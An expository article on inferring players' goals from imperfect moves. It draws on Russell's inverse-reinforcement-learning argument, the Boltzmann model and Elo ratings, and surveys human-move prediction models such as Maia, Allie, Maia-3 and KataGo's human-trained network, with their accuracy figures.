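# Models of human play in chess and Go, and what they show about inferring goals from imperfect decisions

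## Does a losing move show a wish to lose?

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no element of chance, in which both players see the whole board and the rules determine who wins. Players nearly always want to win, but they often fail to play the best move. This makes the games useful for studying how an observer can infer what people want from their imperfect decisions, a question in psychology and economics as much as in computer science. Researchers have trained programs on records of human games to predict the moves, including mistakes, that players of a given strength will make. They have also used such records to estimate how skilled players are and how far ahead they look.

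In 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the match as an example in chapter 9 of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping control of advanced AI. He writes that Lee played at least one move that guaranteed he would lose, and that AlphaGo could in some cases detect this, though he does not say which move it was. Russell thinks it reasonable for AlphaGo to infer that Lee preferred to win but had computational limits that kept him from always finding the right move. An observer who wrongly assumed that all players are perfectly rational would have to conclude that Lee wanted to lose, because a perfectly rational player picks whatever move best serves his aims.

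A losing move here means one that gives up a better result, since only such a move can raise the suspicion that the player wants to lose. Late in a lost game, every legal move loses, so even a player who badly wants to win must choose one of them. Players call a losing move a *blunder* when it sharply lowers the player's chance of winning.

Lee's testimony agrees with Russell. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee writes in his memoir that he went into the third game expecting an aggressive opening to trouble the program, and found that he was wrong. He won the fourth game with a move that he intended to make the computer miscalculate. AlphaGo's loss in that game is a clearer case than Lee's losses because DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to win, so its goal was known. Anyone who assumes perfect play must still conclude that AlphaGo, too,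 wanted to lose.

The example matters to Russell because of his proposal for how to build machines, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out in three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, the machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." That behaviour includes mistakes. A machine that assumed Lee's moves were rational and tried to help him would help him lose. Russell concludes that a machine has to understand something of the thinking that produced the behaviour before it can infer the preference. People do this partly by using their own minds as a model of someone else's, but he notes that machines have no such model available.

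### From moves to goals

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible move in each position. Lee's policy would describe completely how he would play, but it would not include what he was trying to do. A *reward function* expresses that aim in numbers, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Swapping the two numbers would make losing the aim, even though the board, pieces and rules stayed the same.

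In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns by trial and error a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says he can train such a program to checkmate its opponent or to lose by changing which result earns the reward, and that the program trained to lose would become extremely good at losing very quickly. Similarly, if Lee had wanted to lose to AlphaGo, he could have resigned after the first move instead of playing a long, difficult game and making a mistake in the middle of it.

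*Inverse reinforcement learning* works in the opposite direction, inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea to papers by Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000). In the Bayesian version, which Russell describes to 80,000 Hours, the observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible goal, and revises it as the behaviour comes in. His example is a person who presses some buttons at a cash machine and takes the money, apparently because they want cash. If the person then steps back and repeats all this while somebody films it, a better guess is that they are acting in a movie.

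If an agent never makes mistakes, a theorem supports inferring its goals from its choices. Russell explains the theorem to the physicist Sean Carroll in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from consistency conditions that are hard to dispute, such as that anyone who prefers sausage pizza to plain and plain to pineapple also prefers sausage to pineapple. They proved that an agent who meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximising some numerical measure of value, even if it never calculates that value. But the agent must be free of error, and in many situations finding the best choice would take a computer until the end of the universe.

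Russell illustrates how far out of reach that standard is. He estimates that a human lifetime involves about twenty trillion motor-control choices. By comparison, he says, a computer at the limits of physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest machine in the world, would take a year to list every sequence of eleven English words. Go is a much smaller problem than a human life, but it is still too large for anyone to play perfectly.

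The alternative is *bounded rationality*, which means pursuing a goal with limited knowledge, time and computation. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) calls it a more realistic standard than perfect rationality, and often a more desirable one, and asks designers to build machines that do not assume that others are rational. Bounded rationality also changes what it means to prefer one thing to another. Russell says he would not be sure which of two Go positions he preferred, because he cannot work out where each one leads. He definitely wants to win, but his preference between the positions depends on a calculation he cannot finish, so his choice reveals both what he wants and how far ahead he could calculate.

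### How much one bad move proves

To weigh a bad move as evidence, an observer needs a model of how often people make bad moves. The usual first choice is the *Boltzmann model*, which takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. Better options are exponentially more likely:

P(move) = exp(β × value of the move) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all legal moves

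The value of a move is how well it serves the player's goal. A single parameter, β (beta), sets how reliably the player picks the better moves. At β = 0 the player ignores value and chooses at random. As β grows, the player chooses the best move more often, and in the limit is perfectly rational. In between, the player makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

Suppose a player has three moves, which leave winning chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and plays the worst. The observer considers two hypotheses. Either the player wants to win, so that the value of a move is the chance of winning, or the player wants to lose, so that its value is the chance of losing. With β = 3 the model gives these probabilities:

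| Winning chance after the move | Probability if the player wants to win | Probability if the player wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 6.5% | 72% |

If the observer assumed that players were perfectly rational, the first and last rows would be 100% and 0%, or the reverse. One bad move would then make the observer certain that the player wanted to lose, however unlikely that had seemed before, unless the observer had already ruled it out completely. A player who made one good move and one bad one would fit neither hypothesis. The observer would have to invent a stranger goal, such as wanting to win until move 40 and to lose after that, and would need a new one for nearly every game people have played.

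The Boltzmann observer does much better. The worst move is about 11 times as likely from a player who wants to lose as from one who wants to win (72 divided by 6.5). If the observer starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that the player wants to lose, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 11, and the probability rises to about 1%. Seeing the best move in a similar position then divides the odds by 11, which returns the probability to 1 in 1,000. The middling move doesn't change the probability, because both players choose it 22% of the time.

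Several bad moves are stronger evidence of a wish to lose than one. If the observer treats each choice as independent, two such moves in a row raise the probability of that wish to 11%, three to 57% and four to 94%. But a player who has misjudged a position will often make several bad moves for the same reason, in which case the choices are not independent and the later ones add no new evidence.

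The strength of the evidence also depends on how many bad moves were available. Suppose a position has one move that leaves a winning chance of 0.9 and thirty that leave 0.1, and β is still 3. Any particular bad move is now only about 1.4 times as likely from a player who wants to lose, because with so many bad moves available, a player who wants to win often makes one too. The one good move is about 89 times as likely from a player who wants to win. With these numbers, a single good move outweighs fourteen bad ones. This seems to be most of the reason why nobody watching Lee was tempted to conclude that he wanted to lose, since he had found so many hard moves.

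Strong players are more reliable, which the model represents with a higher β. On the face of it, this means that the better the player, the stronger the case that a blunder was deliberate. In the three-move example with β at 10, a player who wants to win picks the worst move only 0.03% of the time, while a player who wants to lose picks it 98% of the time. Seeing that move raises the probability that the player wants to lose from the same prior of 1 in 1,000 to 75%.

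Part of the answer is that the observer does not know β either. An observer who gives equal weight to β = 3 and β = 10 puts the probability that the player wanted to lose at only about 2.5%, because the blunder is also evidence that the player is less reliable, and so has a lower β. The rest depends on the position. A champion will almost never miss a win in one move but may well miss a refutation twenty moves deep, yet a single β treats the two errors alike if they do equal damage. The Boltzmann model is convenient, but it treats a mistake as noise around a value the player already knows, and a player who has not looked far enough ahead does not know that value.

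### What the moves leave out

The prior of 1 in 1,000 came from knowing what sort of occasion this was, not from the moves, as a second version of Russell's argument shows. *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, an online essay, recounts that Russell pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in their 1997 match. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov had been trying to lose and had bungled it. The essay gives the argument only at second hand. It reverses the Lee example, because here the absurd reading turns a success into a failure, but the absurdity is the same.

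According to the essay, we find it absurd because we know about the prize money and the title. Its author has tried to lose at chess to encourage his young daughter, and sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left open for her. If an observer of that game initially thought there was a 50% chance that he wanted to lose, the same worst-of-three move at β = 3 would raise that probability to 92%. For the champion, it reached 1%. A bad move can therefore be good evidence that someone is losing on purpose when the setting already makes that likely. The essay's more general lesson is that we cannot infer a goal from behaviour without some outside assumption, and there is a formal proof of this.

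### Why chess and Go suit the question

In a tournament game, the rules and the prize make it clear that the players are trying to win. A researcher can therefore test an inference method by withholding the goal, running the method on the moves, and checking whether it identifies the goal. In most of life, an observer never finds out whether a guess about someone's goal was right. In a conversation with Carroll, Russell contrasts Go with driving. Winning at Go is precisely defined, apart from small differences between countries. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" wants to arrive before the flight leaves, but not by any means possible, and nobody has written down how to trade speed against safety.

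A reward function of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss does not perfectly match a player's goals. Blue Roof Politics reports that Lee felt he had cheated in the fourth game by playing a move he would not have made against a human, and that he avoided doing so in the fifth game and lost. He presumably still wanted to win, but not by every legal means. The reward function leaves out that scruple, though this omission is small compared with what such a simple function would miss about a driver or a patient choosing a treatment.

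Chess and Go also have *engines*, programs built to play the strongest moves, which can be used to judge how well people play. The best engines are now much stronger than the best people. Deep Blue lost its first chess match against Kasparov by four games to two and won the rematch a year later by a single game, according to BBC Science Focus' *AI has dominated chess for 25 years*. In Go, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo played three games against the engine KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor, which Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, a result Lantz treats as an exciting development. An engine that can give one of the world's leading players a head start and still win a game is a good enough judge of most human moves.

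However, an engine's evaluation differs slightly from the value that the Boltzmann formula needs. An engine evaluates a position as if both sides will play well, while a human player cares about the chance of beating this particular opponent. Two beginners may have even chances in a position that an engine evaluates as lost. Lee's winning move in the fourth game targeted a weakness he suspected in AlphaGo, and an evaluation that ignores the opponent would give such a move the wrong value.

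Online servers also store the moves of many millions of games, usually with the players' ratings and often with the time spent on each move. Large samples are needed to measure how often rare errors occur. If players of some strength choose the worst of three moves 6.5% of the time, an estimate of that rate from a hundred such decisions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, while an estimate from ten thousand has a standard error of about 0.25 points.

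Skill has its own measure as well. A *rating* is a number for playing strength, estimated from results against other rated players. In the system of the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with rating R₁ who meets a player with rating R₂ has an expected score of

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect roughly 76 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. A later system, Glicko, adds a measure of how uncertain each rating is. Elo's formula is in fact the Boltzmann formula with two options, in which the ratings stand in for the values and β is about 0.0058.

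The resemblance is only formal, since Elo's formula concerns the results of games and the Boltzmann model concerns the choice of moves. But a rating gives the observer a measure of Lee's skill that doesn't depend on the game in question. Without one, the observer would have to estimate his reliability from the same moves used to infer his wishes, and a bad move could mean either that he is unreliable or that he doesn't want to win.

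## How well can a network predict a chess player's next move?

The Boltzmann model estimates how likely a mistake is from how much it worsens the player's position. A more direct method is to train a neural network on records of human games to predict the moves that players of a given rating choose, rather than the best moves. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which are set by training on examples.) Such a network is called a *human-move model*. Researchers usually score these models by *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the person played. A typical position has 20 or more legal moves, so random guessing would score roughly 5%.

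### Weakening an engine

A chess engine weakened to a beginner's level could lose as often as a beginner does without making the same mistakes, so it might not predict a beginner's moves well. Engines use *tree search*, which means they look ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. Chess websites create opponents for ordinary players by limiting how far ahead the engine may look. Lichess, a free chess server, offers eight such versions of the engine Stockfish.

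McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested move prediction on nine sets of Lichess games, one for each hundred-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The average Lichess rating was 1525, so these bands cover most ordinary players. Each set held about 500,000 positions from 10,000 games between players in the same band. The researchers left out the first five moves by each player, which people often play from memory, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when players may move almost at random.

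Fifteen versions of Stockfish, with search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves in these positions. Depth 5 did worse than depth 1, but depth 15 did best, and the strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level of human skill. Stockfish therefore usually predicts a weak player's moves best when it plays far better than that player.

Every version was also more accurate on strong players than on weak ones. The depth-15 version matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. Even the shallow versions were not most accurate on beginners, which suggests that a shallow search does not reproduce beginners' mistakes. One likely reason is that a depth limit cuts off every line at about the same length, while a person may follow one familiar line for six moves and overlook a simple threat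 elsewhere on the board.

The other engine in the study was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Stopping Leela's training early produces a weaker player. The best of the eight versions tested matched 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish in the study. But each version was about equally accurate at predicting players of every level. One matched 40% of the moves of players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike, so its mistakes were not typical of any one level.

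### Learning from human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia with the same type of network as AlphaZero. The network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each move, and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero trains its policy on games against itself, but Maia was trained on Lichess games between people. For each position in those games that was used for training, the parameters were adjusted to make the move the person had played more probable.

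The researchers trained nine Maia networks, each on 12 million games from one rating band. They also removed the tree search, so Maia predicts the player's most probable move from a single evaluation of the position, without calculating what would follow. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search favoured better moves that the player had missed.

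The lowest score for any Maia network on any of the nine test sets was 46%, as high as the best score for any Stockfish or Leela. That was the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100. Each network did best near the band it had trained on:

| Training band | Band with the highest accuracy | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
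| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

A network's accuracy peaks near the rating it was trained on because players of different strengths choose different moves in the same position. A network trained only on games by players rated around 1100 learns which moves are popular at that level, including the popular mistakes, and becomes less accurate the further a player's rating is from 1100.

Most of the peaks fall slightly above the training band. The paper doesn't explain this, but there are two plausible causes. Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones, so any network will predict stronger players more accurately. Also, a network's first choice is the most popular move in its band. Individual players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than the one a typical player chooses, and a group of 1100-rated players voting on each move would probably play above 1100.

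The networks often choose the same move even when their ratings are far apart. The 1100 and 1900 networks agreed in 65% of positions, and networks 200 points apart agreed in up to 79%. By comparison, Stockfish at depths 5 and 15 agreed in only 47%. So in about two-thirds of positions, Maia predicts the same move for a beginner as for a strong amateur.

All the models in the study became less accurate as the human move got worse, but Maia still predicted blunders best. At least some blunders are common enough among players of a given strength for a network to learn them.

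### One network for every rating

Because Maia's nine networks were trained separately, their predictions can be inconsistent from one rating to the next. In some positions, Maia may predict that players rated 1300 will find the right move, players rated 1400 will blunder, and players rated 1500 will find the right move again, although real players improve more steadily than that.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The network first turns the board into a set of learned features, in the same way for all players. A second stage, called skill-aware attention, then uses the ratings to weight each feature. A feature that matters to a master can therefore count for little when the network predicts a novice's move. The researchers trained Maia-2 on 169 million games, including many between players of unequal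 strength, which the original study had left out.

The researchers measured coherence by tracking the probability of the correct move as they raised the player's rating and kept the position fixed. With Maia-2, this probability rose at every step in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the original networks. In the remaining positions, it fell at some point. The researchers chose not to force it to rise, since players at different levels may really differ in style. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

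Maia-2 is about 0.8 points more accurate than the original Maia networks when each group of players is matched with the network that predicts it best. Maia-2 averaged 53.25% over three groups, while the best Maia network for each group scored 51.5%, 52.6% and 53.2%, an average of 52.4%. Maia-2's lead over the best single Maia network is almost 2 points, but no one would use a single Maia network for every player. Its main contribution is to connect the rating levels, so that a user can ask what a player would do differently at a slightly higher rating.

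### Games as sentences

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) applies the method behind language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, to chess. Its model, Allie, treats a game as a text with 1,968 possible words, one for each way of moving a piece from one square to another. Allie isn't given the board position and has to infer it from the moves so far. Its training started from the parameters of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but with a new vocabulary.

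The players' ratings come at the beginning of the text. Few games exist for any exact rating, such as 1753, so Allie doesn't learn each rating separately. It learns one list of numbers for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and blends them for the ratings in between. A rating of 1750 is an equal mixture of the two. Blending also gives the network nearly the same input for 1750 and 1755, which separate labels would not.

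Allie trained on 91 million *blitz* games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. On 884,049 positions from other blitz games, it matched 55.7% of human moves. The original Maia networks scored 51.6% on the same positions, using the network nearest to the players' rating for each prediction. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7%.

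Allie also predicts how long the player will think and whether the player will resign. Its predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones and account for about half of the variation. They tend to be too short, probably because most blitz moves take under five seconds, which makes a short guess safer. Allie's vocabulary includes resignation as well as moves. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of those where the player continued.

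The thinking times can also be used to set an *inference budget*, the amount of computation, such as the number of positions examined, that an agent uses for a decision. AlphaZero uses the same budget for every move. Zhang and colleagues added a tree search to Allie and made its budget proportional to the time a person would probably spend, with an average of 50 simulated lines of play per move. This raised move-matching accuracy only to 55.9%, with the benefit at ratings of 2300 and above, but it made Allie play much better.

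The researchers measured this in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The three versions in the table were all meant to play at their opponent's level:

| Version of Allie | Move-matching accuracy | Playing strength against opponents rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.7% | 2136 |
| Same search budget for every move | 55.9% | 2318 |
| Budget follows predicted thinking time | 55.9% | 2528 |

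The last two versions have the same accuracy, but their ratings against strong opponents differ by 210 points. Move-matching accuracy counts every position equally, but one bad move at a critical moment can lose a game. A model can therefore agree with strong players on most moves and still play much worse than they do.

### Maia-3

Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is the most accurate of these models on that test. *Matilda* (2026), a separate project that builds on Maia-3, describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves at the time. Maia-3 is a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, which represents its input as units called tokens and repeatedly updates each one using information from the others. Maia-3's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, whereas Allie's are moves.

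Each token starts as a list of 352 numbers. The first 96 record which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stood on the token's square in the current position and in the seven before it. The other 256 represent the two players' ratings, with 128 numbers for each player. As in Allie, each rating is represented by a blend of a weak extreme and a strong one, here set at ratings of 0 and 5000.

The network also needs to know how the squares relate to one another. Distance is a worse guide on a chessboard than in a sentence, where nearby words usually matter most, because a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite corner. Maia-3 therefore uses the position to compute how strongly each square should attend to every other square. In one of the paper's examples, this makes a white rook's square attend to the squares a rook's move away. Another part of the calculation picks out the important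 pieces, and the two combined make the rook's square attend to a pinned black knight. To predict a move, the network scores every pair of a starting square and a destination.

The researchers trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that all levels of skill carried equal weight. They tested it on the same 884,049 positions as Allie:

| Model | Parameters | Tree search | Move-matching accuracy |
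|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | no | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | no | 56.6% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Maia, nearest network | 92 million in total | no | 51.6% |

The margins of error are about 0.1 points, so the differences are not due to chance, but their causes are harder to separate. Maia-2 was trained on rapid games, which allow more time than blitz, while Allie and Maia-3 were trained on blitz games like those in the test. This mismatch probably explains some of Maia-2's 5-point deficit.

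Maia-3 leads Allie by 1.2 points overall, but its advantage varies with the players' level. For very strong players, it improves on the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points, while the gain at low and middle ratings is small. A larger network also helps several times more with strong players than with weak ones.

### Why earlier moves help

The current board contains nearly everything a chess player needs to choose the best move, apart from a few details such as the right to castle and the rule on repeated positions. Tang and colleagues relied on this when they gave Maia-2 only the current position. They accepted that earlier moves might influence people but thought the effect was small.

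Measurements suggest that a network predicts a player's next move better when it also sees the preceding moves. In the 2020 study, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that giving Maia the previous 12 half-moves (six by each player) raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues repeated the comparison with the small version of Maia-3, which scored 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% when also given the last seven positions. Going back 31 positions gave no further gain. The history added 1.4 points, almost as much as the 1.7 points gained by making the network 16 times larger.

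They say this is because players form plans, so a player's recent moves offer clues to the next one. A knight that has just moved halfway to a good square will probably move there next. In an appendix, they add that the earlier moves also provide information about the player.

Neither explanation fits all of the results. The benefit is greatest at low ratings and shrinks steadily as ratings rise, although strong players are usually thought to plan more. And if the history helped mainly by giving information about the player, a longer record should help more than a short one, but it doesn't. A third possibility is that players, especially weaker ones, react to the opponent's last move, which the history shows and the current position doesn't. No one seems to have tested this directly. It matters for inferring goals because a move made in reaction to the opponent may not reveal an intention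 the way a move that follows a plan does.

### Adding the clock

Newer work also considers the time a player has left. *Otter* (2026) combines the last 20 moves, the game format and the remaining time in a network of 15.3 million parameters, and claims the best accuracy so far. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) scores a model separately at four levels of time pressure, from more than half of the starting time left to less than 5%. Its test set includes 47,562 positions at the under-5% level. In a five-minute game, 5% is 15 seconds, so the test for Allie and Maia-3 would exclude these positions.

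Maia-3's developers also removed moves made under time pressure from its training data, so it has had few examples of how people play in a hurry. A player with four seconds left may well choose a different move than they would with two minutes left, even though the position, their rating and their wish to win are the same.

### Two claims of much larger gains

Two other papers report improvements far larger than these gains of one or two points at a time. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 80% to 84%, against 47% to 53% for Maia. Its program tracks textbook principles, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and a simple statistical model trained on only 5,000 games uses them to predict the move.

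The two sets of figures measure performance on different tasks. The program receives a single move and answers yes or no to whether the player chose it. The data is balanced so that half of the answers are yes, so a coin toss would score 50%. Maia has to pick one move from all the legal ones. Its figures in the paper are close to its usual move-matching accuracy, but would be no better than a coin toss on a balanced yes-or-no task.

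Suppose a yes-or-no model is right 82% of the time, for both played and unplayed moves, in a position with 20 legal moves. It will usually accept the move the person played, but it will also accept an average of 18% of the other 19, or between three and four moves. If it then chose at random among the moves it had accepted, and its errors were independent, it would match the human move about 22% of the time. Ranking the moves by score would do better, but we can't work out how much better from the 82% figure alone.

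The test also covers only openings, which the Maia tests mostly exclude, and only players rated 1200 to 1600. When Skidanov and colleagues tried a task closer to Maia's, estimating how likely each move was compared with the others, they could not match Maia. Their program's advantage is that a person can see which principles it uses, but the paper doesn't show that it predicts moves better than Maia.

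Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, report an improvement of up to 39.1%. They use *n-gram* models, which predict the next item in a sequence from how often it has followed the last few items. Their models use only the previous four half-moves. Each of seven skill groups has its own model, and a selector estimates from the game so far which one to use.

The 39.1% gain is over the paper's own baseline, which takes the most confident prediction from any of the seven models. The paper has no comparison with Maia. For the 39.1% figure, a prediction counts as correct if the human move is among the model's top three. When only the top prediction counts, as in move-matching accuracy, the gain is at most 6.6%, and it almost disappears in the middle of the game. The results support the modest conclusion, already shown by the nine Maia networks, that a model for the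 right skill group beats a mixture of models for all groups.

### What the score leaves out

Scores from different tests are hard to compare even when the task is the same. In a forum post on *Nova*, a rival model, its developer reports that Maia-3 scored 54.8% on Lichess games from March 2026, and Maia-2 50.3%. The result deserves some caution because the developer ran the test, but it is 2.3 points below Maia-3's published score. That gap is about twice Maia-3's lead over Allie.

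The standard test also uses only blitz games, and it leaves out the opening moves and those made when time is short. *UniMaia* (2026) explains that researchers commonly exclude these moves to reduce noise, but moves made in a hurry are some of the most interesting for a study of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that most online games are fast, which makes careful play harder to model from data. A score of 57% in blitz does not show how well a network would predict a champion who has thought for half an hour.

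No model could reach 100% on any such test, because players don't all choose the same move in the same position. Suppose that, among players of a certain rating, 50% choose one move in a position, 30% another and 20% a third. A model that predicts these proportions exactly will still name the right move only half the time. The highest possible accuracy is the percentage of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. No one can measure this directly, since most positions occur only once, and even the same player may choose differently on another day.

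Monroe and colleagues think that Maia-3 is already near this ceiling for weaker players, whose play is simple but inconsistent, and that accuracy in predicting their moves levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent but harder to understand, so better models could still predict their moves more accurately. The ceiling also depends on the information the model has. According to *Matilda*, further training on at least 5,000 games by one player can add 4 or 5 points to accuracy, so some of the apparent randomness within a rating group comes from differences between its players.

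Another weakness of accuracy, and a more serious one for inferring goals, is that it depends only on which move the model rates most probable. An observer who wants to weigh a bad move as evidence needs to know how probable that move was. In the example above, a model that gives the three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% has the same accuracy as one that gives them 98%, 1% and 1%, but the second model greatly underestimates the probability of the third move, which one player in five makes.

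Some researchers therefore also report the average probability that a model gave to the human move, which *UniMaia* calls expected accuracy. This measure rewards overconfidence. In the same example, the model with the correct probabilities has an expected accuracy of 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while a model that gives the most popular move a probability of 100% gets 50%. *Perplexity* avoids this problem because it uses the logarithm of the probability given to each human move, so a model's score worsens sharply when someone plays a move it rated nearly impossible. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely moves. Tang and colleagues report 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best of the original networks they tested. Maia-2's advantage in the probability it gave to the human move was clearest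 for errors and blunders.

A model with lower accuracy can be better in other ways. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to imitate 16 world champions and then added a small tree search. The search reduced accuracy but brought the overall pattern of play closer to each champion's style. They argue that accuracy penalises natural variation and does not measure whether a model behaves consistently over many games.

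A model can predict moves without containing any statement of what the player wants. The n-gram models are an extreme case, since they have no board or rules and sometimes predict illegal moves, but still predict some human moves correctly because certain sequences are common. Maia and its successors do estimate who will win, but their training only rewards correct predictions of the result and the move, and never identifies winning as the player's aim. If everyone on Lichess had been trying to lose, the same training procedure would have produced a network that predicted those moves too.

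The networks do contain information about good play. Tang and colleagues looked for it with *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. The probes recovered Stockfish's evaluation of the position more accurately before the stage that takes account of the ratings than after it. After that stage, their accuracy rose with the rating the researchers had set. One interpretation is that Maia-2 computes roughly how good the position is and then discards some of this information to imitate a weaker player. *Playing Dumb* (2026) investigates the same question by separating the concepts inside Maia-2 from the final step that turns them into a move. But an estimate of who is winning is not a reward function, because it doesn't specify which result the player prefers.

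A human-move model gives the observer in Lee Sedol's case half of what Bayes' rule requires. Nearly everyone in its training data was trying to win, so it can estimate how often a player who wants to win would make a given bad move. That estimate, based on real games, can replace the Boltzmann formula's 6.5%. To decide whether the move was deliberate, the observer also needs to know how often a player who wants to lose would make it, and ordinary games contain too few such players for a network to learn from.

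## What changes when the game is Go?

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones don't move, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black plays first, so White receives compensation, known as *komi*, which is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point prevents draws.

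A Go player has many more moves to choose from than a chess player. A player in the middle of a game has about 296, according to *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains an image-generating network to mark the best move on a picture of the board. So a random guess has about a 1 in 300 chance of matching the move a person played, much lower than in chess.

Amateur ranks start at around 30 *kyu* for a beginner and go down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 *dan* to 9 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. When two amateurs of different ranks play, the weaker one can get a head start of roughly one extra stone on the board for each rank between them. These extra stones are called *handicap stones*.

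Go also has a margin of victory, measured in points. One player may want only to win, while another wants to win by as many points as possible, and these goals sometimes lead to different moves. Chess has only wins, draws and losses, so players' goals can't differ in this way.

### Predicting people in order to beat them

Researchers first built models to predict human moves in Go as a step towards strong programs. In 2006, David Stern, Ralf Herbrich and Thore Graepel used Bayesian statistics to learn which local patterns of stones experts like to create. They trained their system on 181,000 expert games, and it predicted the professional's move in 34% of test positions. In 2014, two groups used convolutional networks, which scan the whole board with the same small filters and were already successful at recognising images. The better of the two networks reached 55% accuracy.

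AlphaGo started the same way. DeepMind trained its first network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS server, and the network predicted about 57% of their moves. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play against itself. The copy was the stronger player, but the original was better at suggesting moves for AlphaGo's tree search to examine. DeepMind attributed this to people considering a more varied set of promising moves.

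AlphaGo's successors learned entirely from self-play and became stronger than AlphaGo. After that, a program no longer needed to predict human moves to beat human players.

### KataGo's human-trained network

In July 2024, the developers of KataGo, the engine that later played Shin Jinseo, returned to human games in order to imitate people. KataGo's release notes describe the training data only as "a large number of human games" by players of different ranks and periods, and they give no accuracy figure. The first detailed measurements came from Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves in Go?*

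A single network covers every level of play. It takes the position, both players' ranks and the date of the game as input. A user can ask for the moves of an amateur at any rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan, either before or after the openings associated with AlphaZero became popular. For professionals, the user chooses a year between 1800 and 2023.

The release notes show how the network's predictions change with rank in one position. At 20 kyu, it predicts that Black will respond right next to White's last move. At 1 dan, it predicts a move that makes good local shape. At 9 dan, its top prediction is a move at a weak point elsewhere in White's position, which is one of the best moves on the board.

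Hsueh and Ikeda tested the network on games from Fox, a Chinese server, using 1,000 games at each rank. The table also converts their likelihood figures into perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Rank | Move-matching accuracy | Perplexity | Accuracy after favouring moves near the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 40.0% | 10.2 | 46.8% |
| 10 kyu | 44.4% | 8.0 | 50.2% |
| 4 kyu | 47.3% | 6.8 | 52.2% |
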